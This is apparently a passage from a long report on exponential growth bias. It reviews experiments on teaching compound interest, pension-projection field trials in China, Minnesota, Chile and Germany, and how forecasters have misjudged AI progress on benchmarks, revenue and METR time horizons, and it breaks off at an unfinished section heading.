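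The students had learned the rules well but soon forgot them. Those with the short rule applied it correctly to an average of 7.5 of the 8 questions on the first day and 4.7 three weeks later. With the longer rule, the average fell from 7.0 to 2.1. One additional multiplication evidently made the rule much harder to remember, even for business students. The Rule of 72 is simpler than either, but the correction for fast growth would add a similar step.

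The effects of practice lasted better, which fits the results of Ambuehl and colleagues. But part of practice's advantage comes from Foltice's choice of rules. The short rule is inaccurate, so even someone who applied it perfectly would have a bias of 0.42. When Foltice counted answers that applied a rule correctly as unbiased, the rule groups' improvement after three weeks rose to 0.28, about the same as for practice. A more accurate rule that was just as easy to remember might therefore have worked as well as practice.

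The results also leave out 109 of the 251 students, who gave too many impossible answers in at least one round. Many of them had used a version of the savings formula and calculated debts larger than the loan. Their exclusion left only 24 to 30 students in each of the three loan tutorials, and it is unknown how well the tutorials' effects would have lasted among the most confused participants.

Students gave higher ratings to the training they forgot faster. On the first day, they were asked whether the tutorial had made the questions easier. The groups that had learned a rule gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the practice group. An organisation that relied on such ratings would therefore have chosen the training whose effects faded sooner.

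### Longer follow-ups

The effects of teaching can last longer when the teaching itself is longer. Foltice reports that, in his earlier work with Langer, students could still use the savings formula 18 to 20 months after learning it thoroughly. These were business students who had a calculator and a simple question, so they only needed to recall one formula that their subject uses often.

Short lessons for the general public are a harder test. In *Evaluating the Effect of a Low Cost Online Financial Education Program*, Clark (2024) used two surveys to examine whether reading short stories about compound interest, inflation and risk diversification improved older Americans' financial knowledge and eased their financial distress.

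*Five Steps to Planning Success* (Heinberg, Hung and colleagues, 2014), an earlier American experiment, also measured knowledge, using exam-style questions. Such measures need caution because, in the 2014 video experiment, people who had learned the rule scored much higher on the test but priced investments no better. A lasting gain in knowledge would therefore not prove a lasting improvement in decisions.

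The same caution applies to reviews that combine many trials. *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors*, by Tim Kaiser and co-authors, pooled 76 trials in 2020 and reached the conclusion in its title. But the video without practice also affected both knowledge and behaviour, without measurably improving decisions.

### Remedies that need no memory

Because people forget so quickly, Foltice suggests that a short tutorial may be most useful just before the decision it is meant for. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer had proposed such "just-in-time" teaching in 2014. If every bulletin prints an exact doubling time, as suggested earlier, readers don't have to remember anything, and they avoid the errors that come from using the Rule of 72 at high growth rates.

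Other remedies may or may not rely on memory, depending on how they are delivered. People do not have to remember to estimate in steps if a questionnaire asks for each intermediate estimate, but those who have to think of the steps themselves rely on memory as much as people who have learned a rule. A newspaper could print the Vilnius lesson on graph scales beside every logarithmic graph, so that readers would not have to remember it.

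None of the experiments on framing, stepwise estimation or graphs described in the earlier sections brought participants back weeks later. When a format always accompanies the information, it matters most whether the format still works after many readings. Regular readers might stop paying attention to a doubling time, or they might get quicker at counting doublings. A later test without the doubling time would instead measure whether readers had learned to manage without it.

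## Field trials of lessons, projections and calculators

A pension fund can tell its members what their savings will grow to instead of teaching them about compound growth. Members then don't have to remember or calculate anything. Researchers in several countries have tested such projections on real retirement savings, and a trial in rural China also tested whether a lesson has any further effect once people have the figures.

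### Projections and a lesson in rural China

China introduced a voluntary pension for rural residents in 2009. In the county where the trial took place, members contributed 100 to 500 RMB a year, the government added 30 to 50 RMB, and the balance earned 2.5% interest. Almost everybody joined, but most paid only the minimum. In *Financial illiteracy and pension contributions*, Song (2020) tested whether they paid so little because they underestimated compound interest.

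In 2011 a research team visited 1,104 households in 14 villages to explain the pension and register their contributions for the year. The first household on a road went into the control group, the second received a projection, the third received a lesson and a projection, and the rotation then repeated. The projection showed that someone who contributed for 15 years from age 30 would receive 1,259 RMB a year after turning 60 if they paid the minimum and 2,224 RMB if they paid the maximum.

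The lesson began with three questions, including what 100 RMB would become after 30 years at 9%. The interviewer gave the correct answer, 1,327 RMB, and explained that interest stays in the account and earns interest itself. These households then saw the same projection as the others.

| Group | Average contribution, 2011 | Gain over control, 2011 | Gain over control, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 133 RMB | – | – |
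| Projection | 156 RMB | 25 RMB | 21 RMB |
| Projection and lesson | 182 RMB | 53 RMB | 45 RMB |

The gains in the table are adjusted for differences between households and villages. Depending on the statistical model, the projection raised contributions by 15–19%, and the projection with the lesson raised them by 37–40%.

These figures come from administrative records, so they show what households paid rather than what they told an interviewer. But households chose the amount at the end of the visit, in front of the person who had just taught them, and some may have wanted to please that person. They could still change the amount before paying, but only about 1% did.

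The gains were nearly as large seven years later, a much longer follow-up than in any of the teaching experiments. But only 9% of participants changed their contribution in that time, which Song attributes to inertia. The gains could therefore have lasted even if participants had forgotten the lesson.

### Whether understanding made the difference

Both treated groups saw the same pension figures, so the lesson must account for the additional 28 RMB. Song argues that the lesson worked by improving people's understanding of compound interest. If so, it should have had more effect on people who had underestimated compounding than on people who had overestimated it.

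More than half of the households that received the lesson could not answer the question about 9% interest. Of the 155 that did answer, 73% chose too low a range and 9% too high a range. The lesson raised contributions by 56 RMB among households that gave no answer and by 70 RMB among those that gave the lowest answers. Households that had overestimated compounding paid about 22 RMB less than similar households in the control group, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

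This pattern suggests that the lesson did more than urge households to contribute, which should have raised everybody's contributions. But 9% of 155 is only about 14 households. Also, among households that had underestimated compounding, the effect did not grow steadily with the size of the error. It was 70 RMB for the lowest answers, 23 RMB for the next range and 53 RMB for the range just below the correct answer.

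Among people under 40, the projection alone added 43 RMB, almost as much as the 55 RMB it added with the lesson. Among people over 40, it added only 14 RMB alone but 50 RMB with the lesson. Song explains that the projection described someone who starts at 30, so the lesson helped older people work out what it meant for them. If so, a projection for each person's own age might have made much of the lesson unnecessary.

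Compounding also made the least difference to the pensions of older participants, who gained most from the lesson. Someone who pays in 100 RMB a year from age 45 to 60 at 2.5% ends up with 1,838 RMB before subsidies. Ignoring compounding and calculating simple interest gives 1,800 RMB, an error of 2%. In the lesson's example of 9% over 30 years, the same mistake gives 370 RMB instead of 1,327. Older participants may therefore have remembered a dramatic example that hardly applied to their own pensions.

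The most direct evidence on understanding comes from a test during the same visit, in which households estimated what 100 RMB would become after 30 years at 6%. Of those that had received the lesson, 7.0% chose the correct range, compared with 3.5% of the control group. The lesson group's answers were also significantly closer to the correct one on average. But 6.3% of the households that had received only the projection also chose the correct range, and the two treated groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). The lesson clearly increased contributions more than the projection did, but the test does not show that it increased understanding more.

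Song also estimated the bias with a damped-exponent model of lifetime saving. The fraction of the exponent that people take into account, β, was 0.33 in the control group and 0.91 after the lesson. That would mean the lesson nearly eliminated the bias, which is hard to believe when 93% of the taught households failed to give the right answer. The model allows only the bias to differ between the two groups, so it attributes the higher contributions to a better understanding of compounding, even if some people contributed more because they came to trust the pension more.

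### Projections by post

Printed brochures are cheaper than visiting every household. *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?* (Goda, Manchester and Sojourner, 2012) tested them among 16,881 employees of the University of Minnesota. Nearly all of the employees already had a compulsory retirement plan, and about 24% also paid into a voluntary one. The researchers randomly assigned whole departments to receive one of three brochures or none, and compared the university's records from October 2010 and May 2011.

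All the brochures explained how to join the voluntary plan or change a contribution, and plan members also received the necessary form. One version added a graph of what various extra contributions would be worth at retirement. Another included the graph and also showed the yearly income that this money would provide.

| Brochure | Employees who changed their contribution | Change in yearly contribution, compared with control |
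|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | – |
| Advice | 0.8 points more | +$36 |
| Advice and projected savings | 1.4 points more | +$60 |
| Advice, projected savings and income | 1.2 points more | +$85 |

Only the $85 effect differs significantly from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about $13 to $158. It is worthwhile because the brochure cost little and contributions in the control group rose by only $83 over the same months. But it came from very few people. For every 1,000 employees who received the full brochure, about 12 more changed their contribution than would have without it.

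Goda and colleagues also report that, among employees who changed their contribution, those with the full brochure increased it by about $1,150 a year more than those in the control group. Because the brochure influenced who made a change, these two groups are not comparable, and the difference between them does not isolate the projection's effect on a person who acts on it. The random assignment does support the $85 average across all employees.

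It is also unclear how much the projections contributed. The advice and forms alone produced two-thirds of the full brochure's effect on the number of people who made a change, and the differences in dollars between the three brochures could be due to chance. Some employees may have needed only a reminder and a form.

### Personal forecasts and pension dashboards

In *Personalized Information as a Tool to Improve Pension Savings*, Fuentes, Lafortune and colleagues (2023) gave their control group advice too, which makes the effect of a personal forecast easier to isolate. They installed computer kiosks in eight government service offices in and around Santiago, Chile, and about 2,500 people took part. Everybody received three suggestions: contribute in more months of the year, save voluntarily, and retire later. The control group read how much each step would raise a typical pension, as a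 percentage. The treatment group saw a forecast of their own pension in pesos and how much each step would add to it.

The personal forecast raised voluntary saving by about 10% over the next eight months, but the effect then disappeared. Because few Chileans save voluntarily, total pension saving did not rise significantly. The kiosks cost about $5 per participant and produced about $4 of extra voluntary saving in nine months.

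The average effect combines two opposite reactions. Participants had guessed their pensions before seeing a forecast. The guesses were about right on average, but typically off by about two-thirds of the forecast pension. People who had expected too much tended to save more voluntarily afterwards. Those who had expected too little paid less into their compulsory accounts, apparently because some moved into informal work, where employers do not deduct contributions.

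*Disparities in financial literacy, pension planning, and saving behavior* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2023) reports a German test of a pension dashboard, an app that adds up a person's state, company and private pensions and shows the total as a monthly income. Most of its figures come from the annual statements that pension providers already send out. The dashboard mainly spares people the work of finding and combining these figures, so its success is only weak evidence about exponential growth bias.

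The researchers recruited customers of two banks in 2017 and followed their accounts for up to eight months. Savings at the banks increased more among dashboard users than in the control group. Almost all of the effect came from people with lower financial literacy, defined as missing at least one of four questions. This suggests that a simple overview most helps people who would struggle to produce their own.

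Only 1,061 of the 7,046 people assigned to the dashboard supplied the necessary documents, so the main comparison is not fully randomised. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues compared changes in saving over time to allow for lasting differences between users and the control group. They found a similar pattern when they compared people by their original assignment.

### Knowledge and certainty

A projection can change what people do without teaching them how the underlying system works. In a telephone survey ten months after their visit, Chileans who had received a personal forecast rated their own knowledge of the pension system higher than the control group. They were also more likely to know the retirement age, but no more likely to know how the system calculates pensions or what percentage of their wages it takes. The survey reached only about 40% of participants.

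The results in Minnesota were similar. About 22% of employees answered a survey after the trial. Those who had received the full brochure felt better informed and were about 5 percentage points more likely to have tried to work out how much they needed to save. They did not report a better understanding of how saving affects retirement income, but most employees already strongly agreed that they understood it. Neither survey measured whether the projections improved people's own estimates of compound growth.

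Projections also made people more certain, which helps only if they have learned something that justifies it. The German dashboard users reported a better overview of the pensions they had built up so far, which is reasonable because the dashboard had just listed them. In Minnesota, the full brochure made people more certain about their retirement income, but also about their retirement age and future investment returns, even though it only assumed a return and gave no evidence for it. Goda and colleagues acknowledge that this added certainty could be harmful.

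The way the projection is presented may encourage such false certainty. The Chilean pension regulator's online simulator gives a range of possible pensions, but the kiosk version showed only the average. This made the forecast easier to read but removed the only sign of its uncertainty.

### The growth rate inside a calculator

A calculator avoids exponential growth bias by compounding correctly, but its result depends on the rate its designer or user enters. Someone aged 35 who saves $100 every two weeks until 65 will have about $125,000 at a return of 3% and $254,000 at 7%, so at least one of these projections will be badly wrong.

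In the Minnesota trial, Goda and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter by randomly varying the projections' assumed return (3%, 5% or 7%), the retirement age (65 or 67) and the extra contributions used as examples in the graph. The assumed return had no detectable effect on saving or on the returns that people expected, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the whole brochure.

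Employees evidently responded to features of the projection that contained no information about how much they should save. Some saw what they would gain from saving $50, $100 or $250 more per pay period, and others saw $100, $200 or $500. These example amounts were arbitrary, but the group with the larger ones increased its yearly contributions by $104 more than the other group, which is about as large as the effect of the entire brochure. A projected retirement age of 67 also seems to have increased saving (by $74, significant only at the 10% level), although people who expect to work longer need to save less.

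Letting users change the assumptions could help, and Goda and colleagues recommend it. Employees who received projections could also use an online tool to enter a different return, retirement age or rate of inflation. But the trial tested the brochure and the tool together, so it does not show whether adjusting the return improved their judgement. The Chilean kiosks allowed people to try other retirement ages and rates of saving, but few did. If most users accept the figures they first see, the designer's assumptions will still determine most results.

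This limit is more serious for AI than for savings, because the doubling time is in dispute. A calculator can show how much a forecast depends on the doubling time, but not which doubling time is right.

### Who looks for help

People who do not suspect they are wrong have little reason to use a calculator. Levy and Tasoff measured how much people value help in a laboratory experiment described in a 2012 draft of their paper. Students in California answered, without a calculator, 32 questions about growing sums, and earned up to $25 depending on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer. Before giving their final answers, they stated how much they would pay for the correct answer and for the use of a spreadsheet.

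On average, the correct answer would have been worth $13.94 to the 49 students who worked without help, but they offered only $5.76 for it. They greatly underestimated how much help they needed. The students with the largest errors were also the most overconfident, so the people who would benefit most from advice would tend not to buy it.

The 38 students who received the spreadsheet were no more accurate than those without it, and would have lost money if they had paid what they had offered for it. Unlike the German business students who did well with a calculator, they may not have known the compound interest formula, which a blank spreadsheet does not supply. A calculator that needs only the starting amount, the rate and the number of years avoids this problem.

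In Levy and Tasoff's survey of Americans, the few who had used a financial calculator online had a median α of 0.96, where 1 means correct compounding, compared with 0.56 among the others. This is some support for such calculators, but people who look for one may be more careful to begin with.

The field trials met the same difficulty. In Chile, so few people completed the process at the kiosks on their own that the researchers hired assistants, who guided more than 93% of the final sample. Users of the regulator's online simulator tended to be older, better paid and better savers than the average member of the pension system. The Germans who uploaded their documents knew more about finance than the control group. Even in Minnesota, where employees received projections without asking for them, those who said they put off thinking about retirement responded less. A projection printed on a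 statement that everybody receives reaches more people than an optional tool, but some will still set the statement aside.

### When saving more counts as success

Most of these trials present higher saving as the main sign that the treatment worked. This presumes that people were saving too little and that saving more brings them closer to what they would choose if they understood compounding.

Goda and colleagues use a simple economic model to show that correcting the bias does not necessarily increase saving. Suppose a man wants to have $100,000 in 30 years and can earn 5% a year. If he ignores compounding, he will think he has to set aside $40,000 today, when about $23,100 is enough. Once he learns this, he may save less, because he needs less to reach his goal, or more, because each dollar earns more than he thought. Both responses are reasonable, so the direction of the change does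 not show whether he has understood.

There was good reason to think that larger contributions would help savers in China. A 45-year-old who paid the maximum could earn a return about 5 percentage points higher than on a bank deposit, largely because of the subsidies. A standard model of lifetime saving implied an average contribution of 225 RMB, more than twice what people had paid in 2010. But Song had no data on other savings, so the extra money may have come from other accounts or from spending that households needed more. The estimate that the lesson raised lifetime welfare by 8.6% comes from the same model that implied the lesson almost completely corrected the bias.

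The case is weaker in Minnesota, where employees already saved a good deal through their compulsory plans. Employees who saw larger example contributions saved more than those who saw smaller ones, though they had learned nothing more about their needs. At least some of the extra saving therefore did not come from correcting exponential growth bias.

The Chilean trial shows most clearly why the amount people save can be a misleading measure of whether a projection worked. People who learned that their pension would be larger than they expected had a sensible reason to save less, which would count as a failure by that measure. Saving less may still have been a poor decision if it meant giving up a formal job. The forecast also made retirement more likely among people who had overestimated their pension the most, although working longer would have increased it. Many of them were unemployed,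 and Fuentes and colleagues suggest that they needed the money at once or expected a state supplement. The same accurate forecast therefore led people to save more, save less or retire, depending on their earlier beliefs and what they could afford.

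## Forecast records and surveys: how people judge AI progress

Most forecasts of AI progress made in 2025 and 2026 turned out too low. Exponential growth bias would produce this pattern, but so would doubting that the trend will continue or starting from outdated figures. Most of the remedies tested on epidemics and savings help people calculate compound growth, so they can improve AI forecasts only where errors in that calculation made the forecasts wrong.

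### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters, who are generalists with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

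Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The other striking case is FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) of very hard mathematics questions. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the questions by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

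Todd scored many of these forecasts in October, before they fell due. Revenue rarely falls and a record score never does, so a forecast for December can prove too low months ahead but too high only when the year ends. Early scoring therefore reveals underestimates before overestimates. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, for example, could still turn out too high. The superforecasters' figure was too low, but underestimates will probably make up a smaller share of the record once the other forecasts fall due.

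A survey from around the start of 2025 produced much better forecasts of benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses answers from 421 people. The AI Digest project recruited them, mainly through its newsletter and X. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
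|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

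The scores in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out around the time of the survey. These enthusiasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, overestimated progress on software problems, and underestimated revenue by nearly half. So even among people who followed the field closely and expected a lot from it, the direction of the error depended on the question.

### Earlier contests

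Some earlier forecasts were further off. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's best scores on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of exam questions, where they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. They underestimated progress on a test of video understanding by a smaller margin. Progress was slower than they expected on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image recognition withstands deliberately misleading pictures.

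The 50.3% result came out on the exact date the forecasts were for. If it had appeared a day later, the surprise on MATH would have been much smaller. A professional forecasting team that Steinhardt paid separately had given a score that high by 2026 only about a one-in-four chance, so the Hypermind forecasters were not simply careless.

Forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal probability distributions for benchmark scores in June 2023. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and moderately underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

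Metaculus also ran a tournament with cash prizes, and its results do not fit well with exponential growth bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports no overall bias across the 69 resolved questions, but only because forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores cancelled out their overestimates of computing power and the number of new research papers. Exponential growth bias should have made forecasters underestimate computing power and paper counts most, because both have long grown roughly exponentially, while a benchmark score cannot pass 100%. Prieto warns that some of these measures had little to do with AI, since the questions on computing power included supercomputers built for other purposes, and that paper counts over six months depend heavily on conference dates.

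In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants had given to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
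|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters in the same tournament greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. These forecasters were evidently able to imagine explosive growth, since they expected it of carbon capture even though they doubted it for AI.

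### Signs of a failure to compound

One way to look for exponential growth bias is to compare two forecasts of the same quantity by the same people. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR measures, at a success rate of 80%. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Panel members estimated the highest value it would reach by the end of 2026 and the year in which it would reach 8 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the medians. The two middle columns below extend each group's path from 1.5 hours in April through its December forecast, the first at a constant percentage growth rate and the second in a straight line.

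| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours if growth compounds | 8 hours on a straight line | Median date the group gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

All three groups gave later dates than compounding would imply. The superforecasters' date matches a straight line, as it would if they neglected compounding. The experts' date is more than a year later than a straight line would give, and the public's is about eight years later. A person can fall below the straight line by compounding far too weakly, as many participants did in the 1975 pollution experiment. But the panel may have expected progress to slow, and nobody had told them to assume it wouldn't. The medians for the two questions may also come from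 different people.

Swiss students judged an epidemic better when they estimated a date instead of a number of cases, yet in the panel's forecasts of AI, the dates were more conservative than the levels. The students knew that the growth rate was fixed and roughly how long epidemics take, while the panel had no such knowledge about AI.

Even the forecasts for December were probably too low. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months. A month earlier, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), two members of the AI Futures Project had put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 and 4.5 months. A four-month doubling time would raise the time horizon from 1.5 hours to about 6.4 hours by December,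 close to the 6 hours that Todd had predicted. Even someone who compounded correctly would fall short of that figure if they used the panel's slower rate.

Todd admits to one mistake that does resemble exponential growth bias. Early forecasts on the list treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, when the equivalent on a steady exponential path would be from 10% to 20%. That comparison holds only while scores are low, because a system that scores 60% cannot double its score. Benchmark scores level off even when the AI keeps improving at the same pace, so FrontierMath, the most dramatic miss in the record, is weak evidence about compounding.

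### Other reasons for low forecasts

Failure to compound can explain very little of the error in the 2025 survey's revenue forecasts, because forecasting one year ahead requires only one multiplication, which most of Levy and Tasoff's participants managed. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion. But that figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was already about $6.4 billion. It then grew 4.8-fold. The outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth each made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4.

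Epoch AI attributes more of the error to the growth rate respondents assumed, because many wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. That rate was a reasonable reading of the past, but the forecasts failed because growth sped up, which a lesson on compound interest would not have helped respondents predict.

Old figures also misled superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Google's Minerva model had already reached 50% that summer. Steinhardt suggests the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of Minerva in time.

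Todd attributes the earliest errors mainly to doubt that a trend would last. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to the older pace, and Todd's forecasts often lay halfway between the two. A forecaster who does this can compound both trends correctly and still end up too low. Splitting the difference wasn't foolish, given what was known at the time.

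A similar doubt may explain forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that the hardest set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. Each additional solution therefore adds almost 7 percentage points, and the score can suddenly move several years ahead of a smooth forecast.

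Superforecasters may also have been cautious about unusual outcomes in general, because most dramatic events that people ask forecasters about never happen. Across the 38 scored questions of the 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Expecting little change works well on most subjects, but it would have made these forecasters much less accurate on AI. Four results are weak evidence that they judged poorly, though, because an event with a 7% probability should happen occasionally, and a single advance in language models could raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together.

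### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an AI time horizon starts at 2 hours and doubles every four months, reaching 16 hours after a year, and suppose five people had forecast 8 hours.

| What the person believes | What this implies after a year | Reason for the forecast of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours now, doubling every 4 months | 16 hours | Failure to compound |
| 2 hours now, doubling every 6 months | 8 hours | An older, slower growth rate |
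| 2 hours now, doubling every 4 months until growth stops at 8 hours | 8 hours | Doubt that the trend will last |
| 1 hour now, doubling every 4 months | 8 hours | An outdated starting figure |
| 2 hours now, doubling every 4 months, but 16 hours sounds too extreme to put down | 16 hours | Caution about unusual outcomes |

A forecasting contest would give all five people the same score. Teaching people to calculate compound growth would help only the person who believes in steady doubling but miscalculates it. The people using an old growth rate or starting figure need newer data, and the person who expected growth to stop held a view that could have been right.

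Researchers could separate these cases by asking each forecaster for the current level, the expected doubling time and any change they expect in it, along with the forecast. To remove uncertainty about the trend, they could also ask what a time horizon of 2 hours today will be in a year if it doubles every four months without interruption. Anyone who still answers 8 hours rather than 16 has failed to compound. Asking for a range as well as a single number would help to identify caution, since a cautious forecaster might give 8 hours as the best guess but assign 16 a substantial probability.

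Forecasters' written explanations give only limited evidence of how they reasoned. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which helps to show what people had in mind when they expected fast or slow progress. But of the 33 explanations that accompanied revenue forecasts in the 2025 survey, 22 were too vague to show even whether the writer had understood which revenue figure to predict. Some people said they were extrapolating previous trends without saying which trends.

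### Forecasts that were too fast

Many forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. The prediction that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed: that radiologists would become obsolete (Geoffrey Hinton), that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk), that it would write 90% of code by then (Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman of OpenAI). The site selects the boldest public claims, so its one-in-five success rate describes such statements better than AI forecasting as a whole.

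Some ordinary forecasters overreacted too. In the 2025 survey, a few people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI thinks is the highest score theoretically possible. Those whose forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high argued, among other things, that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Their reasoning about growth was sensible, but they misjudged where the curve would flatten.

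People seem more prone to overestimate AI's effects on society than its test scores. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, and about 0.6% did. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workers, on average, see a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If that were accurate, one worker in five would lose a job this way, yet Todd saw no large effect on employment by October 2026. The two years are not over, and people who answer "50%" because they have no idea can push the average up. Still, people can underestimate how fast AI is improving and also overestimate how soon they will lose their jobs to it.

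### Revised timelines and lasting disagreement

The most informed forecasters revise their dates often. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons for the change, two of which directly involve exponential growth. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, which raises growth over two years from a factor of 21 to a factor of 64. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace.

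In November the group made a much larger change after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

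Their calculations show that knowing whether a trend is exponential does little, on its own, to predict when AI will reach a milestone. A straight-line extrapolation of the AI's skill at choosing promising research puts AI that can replace the best researchers in the second half of 2027, while an exponential extrapolation of how much faster staff say they work with AI puts it in mid-2028. The straight line reaches the milestone first because it follows a different quantity. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group had already noted that people strongly disagree about whether the time horizon grows even faster than exponentially as more computing power and better methods go into AI, and that the answer could change the forecast enormously.

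Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. According to Epoch AI, Erdil had earlier argued publicly for a wait of several decades, so this estimate appears to have shortened. Full automation is a broader milestone than beating experts, so part of the gap between Erdil and the AI Futures Project comes from the definitions. Epoch AI attributes another part to Erdil's doubt that benchmark scores measure progress towards automation well. Erdil could therefore accept the same trend as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, compound it the same way and still arrive at a much later date.

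The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more conservative still. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the likely year if that happens. Superforecasters gave 2047. Both groups answered in the same weeks that METR's new result nearly exceeded their forecasts for December.

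A good short-term forecasting record is weak evidence of being right about the long run. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy showed no relation to their beliefs about risks by 2100.

People do change their minds after surprises, but slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technological importance. The average estimate rose by 0.20 points among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters, and only 0.07 among the public. The feedback these people received was similar to that in the epidemic experiments, but it was spread over nine months and mixed with everything else they read about AI.

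### Experts and officials

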